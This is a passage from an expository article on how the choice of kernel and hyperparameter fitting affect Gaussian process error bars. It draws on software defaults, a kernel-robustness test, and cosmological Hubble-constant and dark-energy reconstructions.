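This assumption can change the error bars, even when the size of the nugget was chosen for numerical reasons. Suppose ℓ = 1 and the only two measurements are at x = −0.005 and x = 0.005. Without a nugget, they reveal the function's value and slope near zero, and the standard deviation at x = 1 is 0.51. With a nugget of 10⁻⁴, the model treats much of the difference between the two readings as noise, so they give less information about the slope and the standard deviation rises to 0.71. With a nugget of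 10⁻⁶, the standard deviation is almost the same as with none. Karvonen and Oates acknowledge that opinions differ on nuggets in general, but they see no sense in choosing a kernel by default and then altering the model so that the computer can handle it.

### Software defaults

Many analysts use the squared exponential because it is their software's default. If the user names no kernel, *GaussianProcessRegressor* in scikit-learn, a Python machine learning library, uses a squared exponential with a fitted amplitude and lengthscale, and adds 10⁻¹⁰ to the diagonal of the kernel matrix. An older version kept the amplitude and lengthscale at 1 unless the user changed them, so converting the inputs from metres to millimetres could greatly change the error bars. The squared exponential is also the default in MATLAB's regression function, according to MathWorks' *Kernel (Covariance) Function Options*,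 and in the regression model of the Python library GPy. The documentation of GPyTorch, another Python library, recommends it as a starting point for users unsure which kernel to choose.

GPy's regression code defaults to the squared exponential kernel, although David Duvenaud's online guide, *The Kernel Cookbook*, praises GPy and the MATLAB package GPML for deliberately having no default. Duvenaud's reason is that the kernel determines almost all of how a model generalises, and the user knows the problem best. The R function *default_gp* uses a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 and a nugget of 10⁻⁸ for stability.

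BoTorch, a library for finding the best settings of an expensive process with the help of a Gaussian process, moved in the opposite direction. Version 0.12.0, released on 17 September 2024 (BoTorch *Changelog*, 2024), replaced the default settings of most of its models, including a change from a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 to a squared exponential kernel. The BoTorch developers said the old settings worked well with few inputs but favoured lengthscales that were too short for problems with many. In a large benchmark study, they found that the new settings and variations of them were among the best performers. This is evidence for the new settings as a whole, not for the kernel alone, because the developers also changed the assumptions about lengthscale and noise and fixed the amplitude at 1. They did not report whether the error bars had the right coverage.

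### The case for the kernel

Karvonen and Oates give several reasons for the kernel's popularity. Its formula is familiar and easy to differentiate, and many integrals involving it have exact solutions. It is the only common kernel that depends on distance alone and also splits into a product with one factor per input. The analyst also doesn't have to choose the smoothness ν, which is hard to estimate from limited data. These properties make the kernel convenient, but they have no bearing on whether its error bars are right.

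The problem is much milder when the measurements are noisy. Predicting far beyond the data requires large positive and negative weights, which magnify measurement errors. For example, a parabola through readings at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 predicts the value at 1 with weights of 36, −80 and 45, which multiply the noise variance by 9,721. Under the squared exponential, the best weights for noisy data are therefore much smaller, and the error bars are wider. Karvonen and Oates prove that the variance still goes to zero everywhere as measurements fill a small region, but they give no rate. Their proof spreads each weight over many neighbouring measurements to average out the noise, so the variance may become small only with an enormous number of points. They consider the kernel far less dangerous with noisy data, but still see no reason to prefer it.

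The small variance is correct if the function really is a draw from the squared exponential process, so a low upper bound on the variance does not prove that the model is overconfident. Karvonen and Oates accept that the model's behaviour is no problem for someone who believes that local measurements can reveal the whole function. Sacks and colleagues recommended the kernel for computer experiments with an analytic response. But an analyst who accepts the kernel by default has usually not considered whether the function is analytic, and the measurements may not show that it isn't.

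For analysts without strong prior knowledge, Karvonen and Oates suggest a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 or ν = 5/2, much as Stein did. For functions that have derivatives of every order, they suggest Gevrey kernels or inverse multiquadrics, a family that includes the inverse quadratic. Inverse multiquadrics are still analytic, but only barely, and their variance grows much faster away from the data than the squared exponential's. The two Matérn kernels also give different error bars. In the earlier example with measurements at x = 0 and x = 1, the standard deviation at the midpoint is 0.31 with ν = 5/2 and 0.41 with ν = 3/2, which is nearly a third larger.

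## Do conclusions change between kernels that look equally reasonable?

Whether a one-third difference in an error bar matters depends on how people use the error bar. Suppose a hospital sounds an alarm when the upper end of the error bar on a patient's predicted heart rate passes a limit. Two sensible kernels that give different error bars may or may not lead to the same decision about the alarm. Stephenson, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the robustness of Gaussian processes to kernel choice*, devised a test for such cases. Their starting point is that analysts usually have only vague beliefs about the function, for example that it is smooth and varies in the same way everywhere. Infinitely many kernels match those beliefs, and most analysts choose one of the few standard ones.

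### Sensitivity and non-robustness

Stephenson and colleagues call two kernels "qualitatively interchangeable" if the analyst's prior beliefs give no reason to prefer one to the other. They distinguish sensitivity from non-robustness. Sensitivity is how much an estimate changes when the model changes, and anyone can measure it. A decision is non-robust if an interchangeable kernel would reverse it, which depends on the analyst's beliefs and the decision threshold.

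If a new kernel raises one patient's predicted heart rate from 100 to 105 beats per minute and another's from 127 to 132, an alarm set at 130 goes off only for the second patient. The predictions are equally sensitive to the choice of kernel, but only the decision about the second patient is non-robust, because that patient's predicted heart rate is near the limit.

### Searching for a kernel that changes the decision

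The test has four steps:

1. The analyst fits the chosen kernel to the data, using the hyperparameters with the highest marginal likelihood (the probability density of the data under the model).
2. The analyst picks a quantity that the posterior determines, such as its 95th percentile at one input, and the threshold at which the decision changes.
3. A computer searches the kernels close to the fitted one for the kernel that pushes this quantity furthest towards the threshold. It widens the search until some kernel crosses the threshold.
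4. The analyst compares that kernel with the original. If the two are interchangeable, the decision is non-robust.

Stephenson and colleagues define "close" in two ways. If the analyst believes that the function varies in the same way everywhere, the search covers only stationary kernels, which depend only on the difference between two inputs. The search adjusts the kernel's spectral density, the weight the kernel gives to each frequency, at 100 frequencies. Each new weight must stay between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the original.

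For a given ε, the error bars can't change by much. For a stationary kernel with spectral density S, a prediction that adds up the measurements with weights $w_i$ has an expected squared error of

$$\int S(\omega)\left|e^{i\omega x}-\sum_i w_i e^{i\omega x_i}\right|^2 d\omega+\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2$$

If S changes by at most a fraction ε at every frequency, this error changes by at most the same fraction, whatever the weights. The posterior variance is the smallest such error, so it also stays within a fraction ε of its original value at every input. With ε = 0.24, for example, the standard deviation can grow by at most 11% or shrink by at most 13%.

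The other kind of search allows the function to vary faster in some places than in others. It replaces k(x, x′) with k(g(x), g(x′)), where g(x) = x + h(x) and h is a small neural network, so g stretches some parts of the input axis and compresses others. A penalty on the size of h keeps the new kernel close to the original, and weakening the penalty widens the search.

### Telling two kernels apart

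Stephenson and colleagues propose two checks for the comparison in the last step. In the visual check, the analyst plots a few functions drawn from each prior and looks for differences in smoothness or in the height or spacing of the bumps. Both sets of draws use the same random numbers, so any visible difference comes from the kernels rather than chance.

The numerical check suits problems with too many inputs to plot. It computes the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two priors at the measured inputs, a measure of how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the distance is α, the prior standard deviations at any one measured input differ by at most α. To judge whether α is large, the analyst repeatedly resamples the data with replacement, refits the hyperparameters, and computes the distance from the original kernel to the refitted one. An analyst who trusts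 the original kernel should be nearly as willing to use the refitted ones. Stephenson and colleagues therefore count the decision-changing kernel as interchangeable with the original if it is no further from the original than the refitted kernels are.

The numerical check has weaknesses. As data accumulate in a fixed region, the refitted kernels converge on the original, so any other kernel eventually looks distant, even one that matches the analyst's beliefs well. The verdict can also depend on how the analyst measures distance. When Stephenson and colleagues repeated their checks with other measures, two of those measures reversed the verdict in two of the examples below, the synthetic extrapolation and the heart-rate alarm. The verdicts on carbon dioxide and handwritten digits stayed the same under every measure.

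### Four examples

Stephenson and colleagues' simplest example has 24 synthetic data points and a squared exponential kernel. The decision changes if the posterior mean at a chosen input moves by 0.01. At x = 6.25, beyond the last data point, a slight adjustment to the kernel was enough to change it. Prior draws from the original and adjusted kernels looked identical, and the distance between the kernels was well within the range of the refitted kernels, so the decision was non-robust. At x = 2.0, in the middle of dense data, the kernel had to change much more to move the mean by 0.01. The resulting kernel produced functions with much lower peaks and shallower troughs, so they did not flag the decision as non-robust.

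For the heart-rate example, Stephenson and colleagues used a model that Colopy and others published in 2016 for detecting deteriorating hospital patients. Its kernel is the sum of a squared exponential, for trends over hours, and a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, for changes over minutes. The alarm sounds if the 95th percentile of the posterior for heart rate 1.5 hours after the last reading exceeds 130 beats per minute. Colopy's data are confidential, so Stephenson and colleagues used patients from a public data set.

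One patient's heart rate was rising at the end of the record. The original kernel put the 95th percentile below 130, and a kernel with ε = 0.24 put it above. Draws from the two priors looked alike, and the second kernel was much closer to the original than the refitted kernels were, so the decision was non-robust. The 95th percentile lies 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, so an 11% increase in the standard deviation raises it by at most 0.19 of the original standard deviation. A wider error bar can therefore explain only part of the change, and the rest must come from a shift in the mean.

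Another patient's heart rate was below 80 and falling. Prior draws from the kernel that set off the alarm passed 130 far more often than draws from the original kernel, and this kernel was much farther from the original than the refitted kernels were. Stephenson and colleagues therefore did not flag the decision as non-robust.

The carbon dioxide example comes from Rasmussen and Williams's textbook, which forecasts the concentration at Mauna Loa in Hawaii using monthly readings from 1958 to 2003. Their kernel is the sum of terms for a smooth long-term trend, a yearly cycle that can slowly change shape, medium-term irregularities and short-term noise. The concentration reached 415 parts per million in 2019, more than three standard deviations above the highest prediction for that year. Under a normal distribution, this should happen about once in 700 cases.

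Stephenson and colleagues looked for a kernel that would have predicted 415 parts per million in 2019. They stretched the time axis unevenly so that the function could vary faster in some periods than in others, since changes in policy or technology could affect emissions. In a preliminary run, this put some of the yearly peaks in the wrong season, so they did not stretch the yearly cycle. The resulting kernel predicted 415, and its prior draws had the same yearly cycle as draws from the original kernel and were nearly indistinguishable from them. Stephenson and colleagues judged the kernels interchangeable and the forecast not robust. They found that the forecast was similarly non-robust when they started from a kernel that an automatic search had built from the data.

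Nobody could have run this search in 2003, because it targeted the value observed later. The search shows that two analysts with the same beliefs and data could have made very different forecasts, but not that either would have found the right one. The numerical check compares the priors only at the measured inputs, all from 2003 or earlier, so it cannot detect what the new kernel does in the forecast years. The claim that the kernels are interchangeable in those years therefore rests on the prior draws.

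In the last example, a Gaussian process classifies 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. With 1,000 training images, it was right 92.79% of the time. Nobody has clear beliefs about functions of 784 pixels, so Stephenson and colleagues asked whether a malicious person could change one prediction by altering the kernel without being noticed. They tried this separately for each of 1,000 test images and succeeded every time. The altered kernels were closer to the original than kernels with slightly different hyperparameters, although each one targeted a single image. The example is stronger evidence about tampering than about honest disagreement between analysts.

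Only the heart-rate decision uses the width of the error bar. The other three depend on the posterior mean, so changing the kernel can reverse a conclusion even if the analyst ignores the error bars.

### Limits of the test

Stephenson and colleagues stress that their method can detect when a decision is not robust to the choice of kernel but cannot prove that it is robust. They compare it to a hypothesis test, which can reject a hypothesis but never prove it. Even if the search finds no interchangeable kernel that reverses the decision, one may still exist.

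The stationary search also excludes some of the most obvious alternatives. A Matérn kernel gives high frequencies many orders of magnitude more weight than the squared exponential does, so the search would reach it only with an enormous ε. A decision that passes the test with a squared exponential kernel might therefore still change with a Matérn kernel.

The search also keeps the noise variance and the assumption of a Gaussian process fixed. Stephenson and colleagues point out that varying these too could only reveal more non-robustness. They don't offer a remedy, and they note that the prior would be pointless if a method's results never depended on it.

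### The expansion of the universe

Cosmologists have compared standard kernels by fitting several to the same data. They use Gaussian processes to reconstruct the Hubble parameter H(z), the expansion rate of the universe when light now seen at redshift z was emitted. Redshift measures how much the expansion has stretched the light, so a higher z means an earlier time. The value at z = 0 is the Hubble constant H₀, today's expansion rate, measured in kilometres per second per megaparsec.

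The Planck satellite's observations of the early universe imply a Hubble constant of about 67.4 ± 0.5, while the SH0ES team's measurement from nearby supernovae gives 73.0 ± 1.0. Because of this disagreement, many cosmologists want an estimate that doesn't assume a particular theory of the expansion. One source of data is a set of about 30 "cosmic chronometers", groups of old galaxies whose age differences give the expansion rate at redshifts between 0.07 and about 2.

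Three papers each fitted five kernels to chronometer measurements, using a prior mean of zero. Maqsood (2026), in *Derivative hierarchy as the origin of kernel-dependent trends in Gaussian process reconstructions*, and Ruchika, Mukherjee and Favale (2025), in *Revisiting Gaussian Process Reconstruction for Cosmological Inference*, each used 32 measurements. Li, Mu and Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Gaussian-process reconstruction of late-time expansion with DESI BAO*, used 37. The table gives their estimates of H₀ with one-standard-deviation errors.

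| Kernel | Maqsood | Li and colleagues | Ruchika and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 70.1 ± 6.6 | 68.8 (+5.8, −6.1) | 69.4 ± 6.3 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 69.3 ± 5.6 | 68.7 (+5.2, −5.3) | 69.3 ± 5.4 |
| Matérn, ν = 7/2 | 68.8 ± 5.2 | 68.3 ± 5.1 | 68.9 ± 5.1 |
| Matérn, ν = 9/2 | 68.3 ± 5.0 | 68.2 (+4.9, −4.7) | 68.5 ± 5.0 |
| Squared exponential | 67.2 ± 4.8 | 66.9 ± 4.5 | 67.2 ± 4.7 |

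In each column, as the kernel gets smoother, the estimate falls by 1.9 to 2.9 and the error bar shrinks by about a quarter. This shrinkage comes entirely from the assumption of smoothness. An analyst would need about 80% more data to get the same reduction from measurements, if errors fall with the inverse square root of their number.

The estimate depends on the kernel partly because H₀ is an extrapolation. The chronometers closest to the present have errors of 12 to 26, and the first precise ones are at redshifts of about 0.18 and 0.20. The model has to extend the curve from there to zero, so its estimate of H₀ depends on the slope. In Maqsood's fits, the slope at z = 0 is 38 ± 31 with the roughest kernel and 47 ± 16 with the squared exponential. Over a redshift interval of 0.18, the steeper slope lowers the extrapolated value by about 1.6, more than half of the total shift.

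Ruchika and colleagues also tried the sum of two squared exponential kernels with different lengthscales, which gave 67.3 ± 6.4. The estimate is almost the same as with a single squared exponential, but the error bar is more than a third wider. As a remedy, they propose treating ν as unknown and averaging over it, which gives about 68.1 ± 4.9. The data only narrowed ν to between about 1.2 and 6.7, a range that includes the values for all four Matérn kernels in the table.

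### Is a shift of two or three units large?

Cosmologists disagree about how much these differences matter. Ruchika and colleagues emphasise that the spread between kernels, 2.2, is about the same as the spread between three cosmological models fitted to the same data. Jiang, Jiao and Zhang (2025), in *Optimizing Gaussian Process Kernels Using Nested Sampling and ABC Rejection*, found differences of up to 2.7 between six kernels and noted that this is nearly half the gap between SH0ES and Planck.

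That comparison exaggerates the importance of the effect, because the error bars are about as wide as the gap. In the fits by Ruchika and colleagues, the SH0ES value is 1.3 standard deviations above the squared exponential's estimate and 0.6 above that of the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2. The Planck value is well within one standard deviation of both. In Stephenson and colleagues' terms, the estimate is sensitive to the kernel, but the conclusion that chronometers alone cannot settle the dispute is the same for every kernel in the table. The shift would matter more if someone quoted the squared exponential's narrower error bar, or combined it with other data, as if the error bar came from the measurements alone.

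The data barely distinguish the kernels. In Maqsood's fits, the observed data are only about 14% more probable under the kernel with the highest marginal likelihood than under the one with the lowest. Maqsood therefore describes the differences between kernels as sensitivity to the prior rather than bias, since nobody knows the true expansion history.

Reasonable selection methods can also lead to different kernels. Jiang, Jiao and Zhang ranked the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 last by a criterion that averages the fit over all hyperparameter values, and first by one that rewards closeness to the data points, though the differences were statistically insignificant both times. *Cosmic chronometers to calibrate the ladders and measure the curvature* (Favale, Gómez-Valent and Migliaccio, 2023) selected ν = 3/2, whereas *Towards a model-independent reconstruction approach for late-time Hubble data*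 (Bernardo and Said, 2021) selected ν = 5/2 and described the problem as "not totally closed".

Changing the input variable can matter as much as changing the kernel. Jiang, Jiao and Zhang refitted their kernels with log(1 + z) instead of z as the input, and the estimates of H₀ fell by about 1.6. A kernel that is stationary in log(1 + z) is not stationary in z, so this change amounts to stretching the input axis, as in Stephenson and colleagues' search. Few cosmologists would have strong prior reasons to prefer either variable.

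In *Nonparametric late-time expansion history reconstruction and implications for the Hubble tension*, Jiang, Pedrotti and colleagues (2024) compared the squared exponential with Matérn kernels of ν = 7/2 and ν = 9/2. They found the effect of the kernel negligible, noticing only a slightly stronger bump near z = 0.5 with the Matérn kernels. This is a weak test, because these are the three smoothest kernels in the table and most of the variation in the error bars occurs among the rougher ones. In the fits by Ruchika and colleagues, going from ν = 3/2 to ν = 7/2 narrows the error bar by 20%, and going from ν = 7/2 to the squared exponential narrows it by only another 8%.

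### A second period of acceleration

The kernel can also change a qualitative conclusion. The expansion of the universe is speeding up today, but in the standard cosmological model it was slowing down until a redshift of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Johnson and Jassal (2025), in *Kernel dependence of the Gaussian Process reconstruction of late Universe expansion history*, looked for this transition in 32 chronometer measurements. The expansion accelerates wherever (1 + z)H′(z)/H(z) is below 1, so the result depends on the slope of H(z) as well as its value.

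They compared stationary kernels with polynomial kernels of the form A(xx′ + ℓ)ᵈ, whose draws are polynomials of degree d. The table includes the standard model's best fit. The misfit is the sum of squared differences between the curve and the data, each divided by its measurement variance.

| Model | Redshifts at which acceleration starts or stops | Misfit |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0.56 and 1.61 | 14.3 |
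| Matérn, ν = 7/2 | 0.54 and 1.44 | 13.6 |
| Polynomial, degree 4 | 0.69 | 14.9 |
| Polynomial, degree 8 | 0.65 | 14.6 |
| Standard cosmological model | 0.62 | 14.5 |

The reconstructions with the squared exponential and Matérn kernels show the universe accelerating at redshifts above about 1.5, then decelerating, then accelerating again. Those with the polynomial kernels show only one transition, although all five curves fit the data about equally well. The redshifts come from the central curves and have no error bars, so they are not evidence that the data require an early acceleration.

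Johnson and Jassal consider new physics unlikely and suspect that the stationary kernels are fitting noise at high redshift. They recommend polynomial kernels for noisy data of this kind, partly because the results resemble the standard model. That is a sensible argument if one trusts the model, but cosmologists use Gaussian processes here to avoid relying on it. The prior mean of zero may also contribute, because a stationary kernel pulls the curve back towards the prior mean where data are sparse. This flattens H(z) at high redshift, and a flat H(z) implies acceleration.

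### Dark energy

Cosmologists describe dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, by the ratio w of its pressure to its energy density. If dark energy is a cosmological constant, w is −1 at all times. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) collaboration, which maps millions of galaxies, has reported a preference of 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations for a changing w, depending on which supernova data it includes. That result assumes a specific formula for w, and several groups have used Gaussian processes to avoid assuming one.

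Modelling the dark energy equation of state, w, without a formula still requires a prior. Lodha and colleagues (2025), in *Extended Dark Energy analysis using DESI DR2 BAO measurements*, used a squared exponential kernel with a prior mean of −1 and a prior standard deviation of 1. Their prior 95% interval for w at a given redshift therefore runs from about −3 to 1.

Li and colleagues combined chronometers, DESI distances, supernovae and a compressed summary of the Planck data, and varied the kernel. They estimated w today as −1.02 (+0.54, −0.50) with the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, −1.00 (+0.29, −0.28) with ν = 5/2 and −0.80 (+0.26, −0.23) with the squared exponential. The error bar is about twice as wide with the roughest kernel (ν = 3/2) as with the smoothest (the squared exponential). This is a larger difference than for H₀, because w depends on the slope of the expansion history. All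 the estimates are within one standard deviation of −1, so the data were compatible with a cosmological constant regardless of the kernel. Li and colleagues caution that this is not evidence against DESI's own result, which uses the full Planck data.

With chronometers alone, smoother kernels lowered the estimate of H₀. The effect reversed in this combined analysis, where the squared exponential gave 70.1 and the less smooth Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 gave 65.7. An analyst therefore cannot tell from one data set whether a kernel will raise or lower the estimate in another.

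The prior mean had an even larger effect on the width. When Li and colleagues used the Gaussian process to model only departures from the standard cosmological model, the estimate of w became −0.98 (+0.09, −0.10), with an error bar less than half as wide as the original. *EFT of Dark Energy with Cosmic Chronometers* (2025) describes a similar comparison of five prior means, all used with the same Matérn kernel. The choice of mean led to noticeable biases where data were sparse, especially in the slope of H(z).

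Other work suggests that the kernel can matter more when the choice of data also changes. According to Li and colleagues, Maqsood and Duary (2026) found in *Model-independent reconstruction of cosmic thermodynamics and dark energy dynamics* that changing both the kernel and the supernova catalogue can turn a w close to −1 into a preference for another value at 2 to 4 standard deviations. The catalogue may account for much of that shift, since Maqsood, Alam and Hossain (2026) found in *Gaussian process reconstruction of scalar field dynamics from recent cosmological data* that the preference for changing dark energy depended strongly on the catalogue. But in Li and colleagues' own analysis, the estimate of w varied more between five kernels (by 0.22) than between four catalogues (by 0.09).

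## Can the data choose the kernel?

Measurements carry some information about the kernel, because each kernel makes some data sets more probable than others. Most Gaussian process software uses this information to fit the hyperparameters automatically, and some methods also search for the kernel's form. The analyst still has to choose the candidate kernels, the noise model, and often a prior for the hyperparameters.

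### The marginal likelihood

A model with a given kernel assigns the n measurements a joint normal distribution with covariance matrix K + σ²I. The marginal likelihood is the density of this distribution at the measured values, and its logarithm is

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m})^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(K+\sigma^2 I) - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

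The first term, the fit term, is zero if every measurement equals the prior mean and becomes more negative as the values become less typical of the kernel. The second is the complexity term. Its determinant is large if the kernel lets the measurements vary widely and independently, which spreads the probability thinly over many possible data sets, and small if the kernel ties the measurements closely together. A very flexible kernel therefore fits almost any data, but the complexity term penalizes it.

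Suppose again that an analyst measures a function without noise at x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 0 and 1. With prior mean zero, amplitude 1 and lengthscale 1, the fit term is −½/(1 − k(1)²) and the complexity term is −½ log(1 − k(1)²).

| Kernel | Fit term | Complexity term | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | −0.79 | 0.23 | −2.40 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | −0.65 | 0.13 | −2.36 |
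| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | −0.58 | 0.07 | −2.34 |

The data are only 6% more probable under the roughest kernel than under the smoothest, although the roughest kernel's error bar at the midpoint is almost four times as wide.

More measurements usually make it easier to tell the kernels apart, but the marginal likelihood depends on the kernel only through the covariances between measured inputs. Predictions also depend on the covariances between measured and unmeasured inputs. For example, multiplying the squared exponential by cos(2πr), where r is the distance between the inputs, gives another valid kernel. The cosine is 1 whenever r is a whole number, so if all the inputs are whole numbers, both kernels have the same marginal likelihood, however many measurements there are. Halfway between whole numbers, the cosine is −1 for every measured input, so the two kernels' predictions have opposite signs.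 In the example, one kernel predicts 0.55 at the midpoint and the other −0.55, both with a standard deviation of 0.17. Any analyst would reject the second kernel, but only because a function that oscillates in step with the measurements is implausible before seeing any data.

### Fitting the amplitude

The most common procedure is to use the hyperparameters that maximise the marginal likelihood, as if they were known. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes or type II maximum likelihood. For the amplitude, the answer has a simple formula if the data have no noise and the prior mean is zero. With K₁ again denoting the matrix for amplitude 1, the best amplitude is

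$$\hat{A} = \frac{\mathbf{y}^{\top}K_1^{-1}\mathbf{y}}{n}$$

The main alternative is leave-one-out cross-validation, which chooses the hyperparameters that best predict each measurement from all the others. The table gives the standard deviation at x = 0.5 for the measured values 0 and 1.

| Kernel | Amplitude fixed at 1 | Amplitude fitted by marginal likelihood | Amplitude fitted by leave-one-out |
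|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Maximising the marginal likelihood reduces the ratio between the widest and the narrowest error bar from 3.9 to 3.3. The fitted amplitude is larger for the squared exponential (0.79) than for the roughest kernel (0.58), because a smooth function is less likely to change by 1 over one lengthscale.

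Fitting helps far more when the original amplitude is badly wrong. For the measured values 100 and −100, it widens the squared exponential's interval at the midpoint from ±0.34 to ±55. Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, point out that with a fitted amplitude, multiplying a function by a constant multiplies its error bars by the same constant.

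Fitting the amplitude also limits how overconfident the model can become as noise-free measurements accumulate. If the function has a finite norm B under the kernel with amplitude 1, the error is at most B times the standard deviation for amplitude 1. The fitted standard deviation is $\sqrt{\hat{A}}$ times that same standard deviation. Since **y**ᵀK₁⁻¹**y** approaches B² as the measurements fill the region, the error is at most about √n fitted standard deviations. For kernels of the Matérn type, Karvonen and colleagues prove essentially the same rate for rougher functions. They call this "slowly" overconfident, because a fixed amplitude can do much worse. The guarantee is still loose, since it allows an error of 100 standard deviations with 10,000 measurements, and it applies only when the lengthscale and smoothness are held fixed.

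The results are more encouraging if the true function is a draw from a Matérn process that is rougher than the model assumes. Suppose there is one input, the true smoothness is 1/2, and the model's is 3/2. With n measurements and a fixed amplitude, the model's variance falls as 1/n³, while the correct variance falls only as 1/n. Karvonen (2021), in *Estimation of the Scale Parameter for a Misspecified Gaussian Process Model*, proves that the fitted amplitude grows on average as n², which corrects the rate. The proof requires measurements spread evenly over the region, so it does not cover large gaps. It also leaves the constants unknown, so the error bars can shrink at the right rate and still be too narrow.

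The choice between marginal likelihood and leave-one-out fitting matters when the true function is smoother than the model assumes. Naslidnyk, Kanagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation*, studied this for the kernel min(x, x′), whose draws are Brownian motion, with smoothness 1/2. Their results suggest that marginal likelihood can keep the error bars in proportion to the errors for functions of smoothness up to 1, and leave-one-out up to 3/2. In an example with smoothness 3/2, the fitted amplitudes (variance multipliers) were 0.067 for marginal likelihood and 0.019 for leave-one-out, so marginal likelihood gave unnecessarily wide error bars, almost twice as wide as those from leave-one-out.

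The marginal likelihood estimate is also an average of squared prediction errors, each divided by its predicted variance. The difference arises because the model predicts each measurement only from those before it in the list. The first few predictions are poor, and their errors stay in the average, so the estimate cannot fall faster than 1/n. Leave-one-out predicts each measurement from all the others, but its errors are correlated. *Fast calculation of Gaussian Process multiple-fold cross-validation residuals and their covariances* (2021) reports that correcting for this correlation leads back to the marginal likelihood estimate. The marginal likelihood estimate is better if the kernel is right, and leave-one-out can be better if it is wrong, so the choice depends on how far the analyst trusts the kernel.

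### Fitting the lengthscale

Fitting the lengthscale as well can widen the gap between kernels. For two noise-free, non-negative measurements a and b, the marginal likelihood is highest when k(1) = 2ab/(a² + b²). For the values 0 and 1, this makes k(1) zero, so the fitted lengthscale shrinks towards zero and every kernel gives a standard deviation of 0.71 at every other input. For the values 1 and 1.1, k(1) is 0.9955, and the fitted lengthscale becomes very long.

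| Kernel | Fitted lengthscale for values 1 and 1.1 | Standard deviation at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 10.5 | 0.0017 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 17.6 | 0.0090 |
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 221 | 0.050 |

All three kernels reach exactly the same marginal likelihood, because with these inputs it depends only on the amplitude and k(1). The widest error bar is about 30 times as wide as the narrowest, and the data give no reason to prefer one over the other.

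If both values are 1, the marginal likelihood keeps rising as the lengthscale grows, and the standard deviation goes to zero everywhere. Karvonen and Oates (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, prove this for Matérn and similar kernels with two or more noise-free measurements. If all the measurements differ from the prior mean by the same constant, the fitted lengthscale is infinite and the model predicts that same difference from the prior mean everywhere with complete certainty. Their realistic examples include two computer models of the same phenomenon whose outputs differ by a constant, and an optimisation program searching a flat region. The pipe whose flow stays at the prior mean until a valve opens is another example. Fitting the lengthscale to readings from before the valve opens reduces the error bars to zero, even where the flow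 has changed.

Near such cases, a tiny change in the data can also change the predictive distribution almost completely, which is why Karvonen and Oates call the procedure ill-posed. In the example, changing the second value from 1.1 to 1.01 divides the squared exponential's standard deviation by about 100.

They show that several obvious remedies fail:

- Leave-one-out cross-validation also gives an infinite lengthscale.
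- Fitting the amplitude at the same time does not prevent it.
- Fitting a prior mean, such as a straight line, only moves the problem to data that lie exactly on such a line.

The problem becomes well-posed if we assume some measurement noise, but the predictions then no longer pass exactly through the measurements. Karvonen and Oates also find numerical evidence that the estimated lengthscale is still infinite if the assumed noise is large enough. A prior on the lengthscale keeps the estimate finite, but they consider this rather arbitrary because the prior then determines the estimate.

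Data that are merely very smooth can also produce long lengthscales. *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions* (Pramanick and Karvonen, 2026) studies the squared exponential kernel with noise-free measurements of a fixed function of one input. If the function contains no frequencies above some limit, as with sin(x)/x, the lengthscale fitted to n measurements grows at least in proportion to √(log n). This bound grows slowly, rising by only about 40% from 100 to 10,000 measurements. The theorem makes no assumption about where the measurements lie, so they could all lie in a small part of the interval. The lengthscale would then grow in the same way even if the function behaved quite differently elsewhere, because the fit uses only the measured values.

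Fitting the smoothness ν has a similar bias. Karvonen (2022), in *Asymptotic Bounds for Smoothness Parameter Estimates in Gaussian Process Interpolation*, proves that with enough noise-free data, the ν with the highest marginal likelihood cannot fall below the function's true smoothness. It can be too high, though he also identifies a class of functions for which it is correct. Bachoc (2020), in *Asymptotic analysis of maximum likelihood estimation of covariance parameters for Gaussian processes*, explains that for a given ν, even unlimited data from a fixed region can determine only a combination of the amplitude and the lengthscale.

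### Averaging over hyperparameters

Maximising the marginal likelihood ignores the uncertainty about the hyperparameters. Hierarchical Bayes instead gives them a prior distribution of their own, called a hyperprior, and averages the predictions over all their values:

$$p(f(x)\mid\mathbf{y}) = \int p(f(x)\mid\mathbf{y},\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\mathbf{y})\,d\theta, \qquad p(\theta\mid\mathbf{y}) \propto p(\mathbf{y}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)$$

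Here θ stands for all the hyperparameters. The variance of the averaged prediction is the average of the posterior variances plus the variance of the posterior means, so it also reflects how much the posterior mean changes with θ.

The integral over the amplitude has an exact answer under the common hyperprior p(A) ∝ 1/A, which treats every order of magnitude as equally plausible. With n noise-free measurements and prior mean zero, f(x) then has a Student's t distribution with n degrees of freedom, centred on the same mean and scaled by the fitted standard deviation. With two measurements, the 95% interval extends 4.3 fitted standard deviations either side of the mean instead of 1.96. In the example with values 0 and 1, the squared exponential's interval at the midpoint widens from [0.25, 0.85] to [−0.12, 1.22]. Averaging over the amplitude matters mainly for small data sets, since it widens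 the interval by 14% with 10 measurements and by 4% with 30.

The average over a lengthscale usually has no exact formula, so programs approximate it by sampling. A compromise that takes less computation is to use the single most probable value given the hyperprior and the data. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), this is a common remedy when there are too few measurements for a good maximum likelihood estimate. It avoids extreme lengthscales but, like empirical Bayes, treats the chosen value as known.

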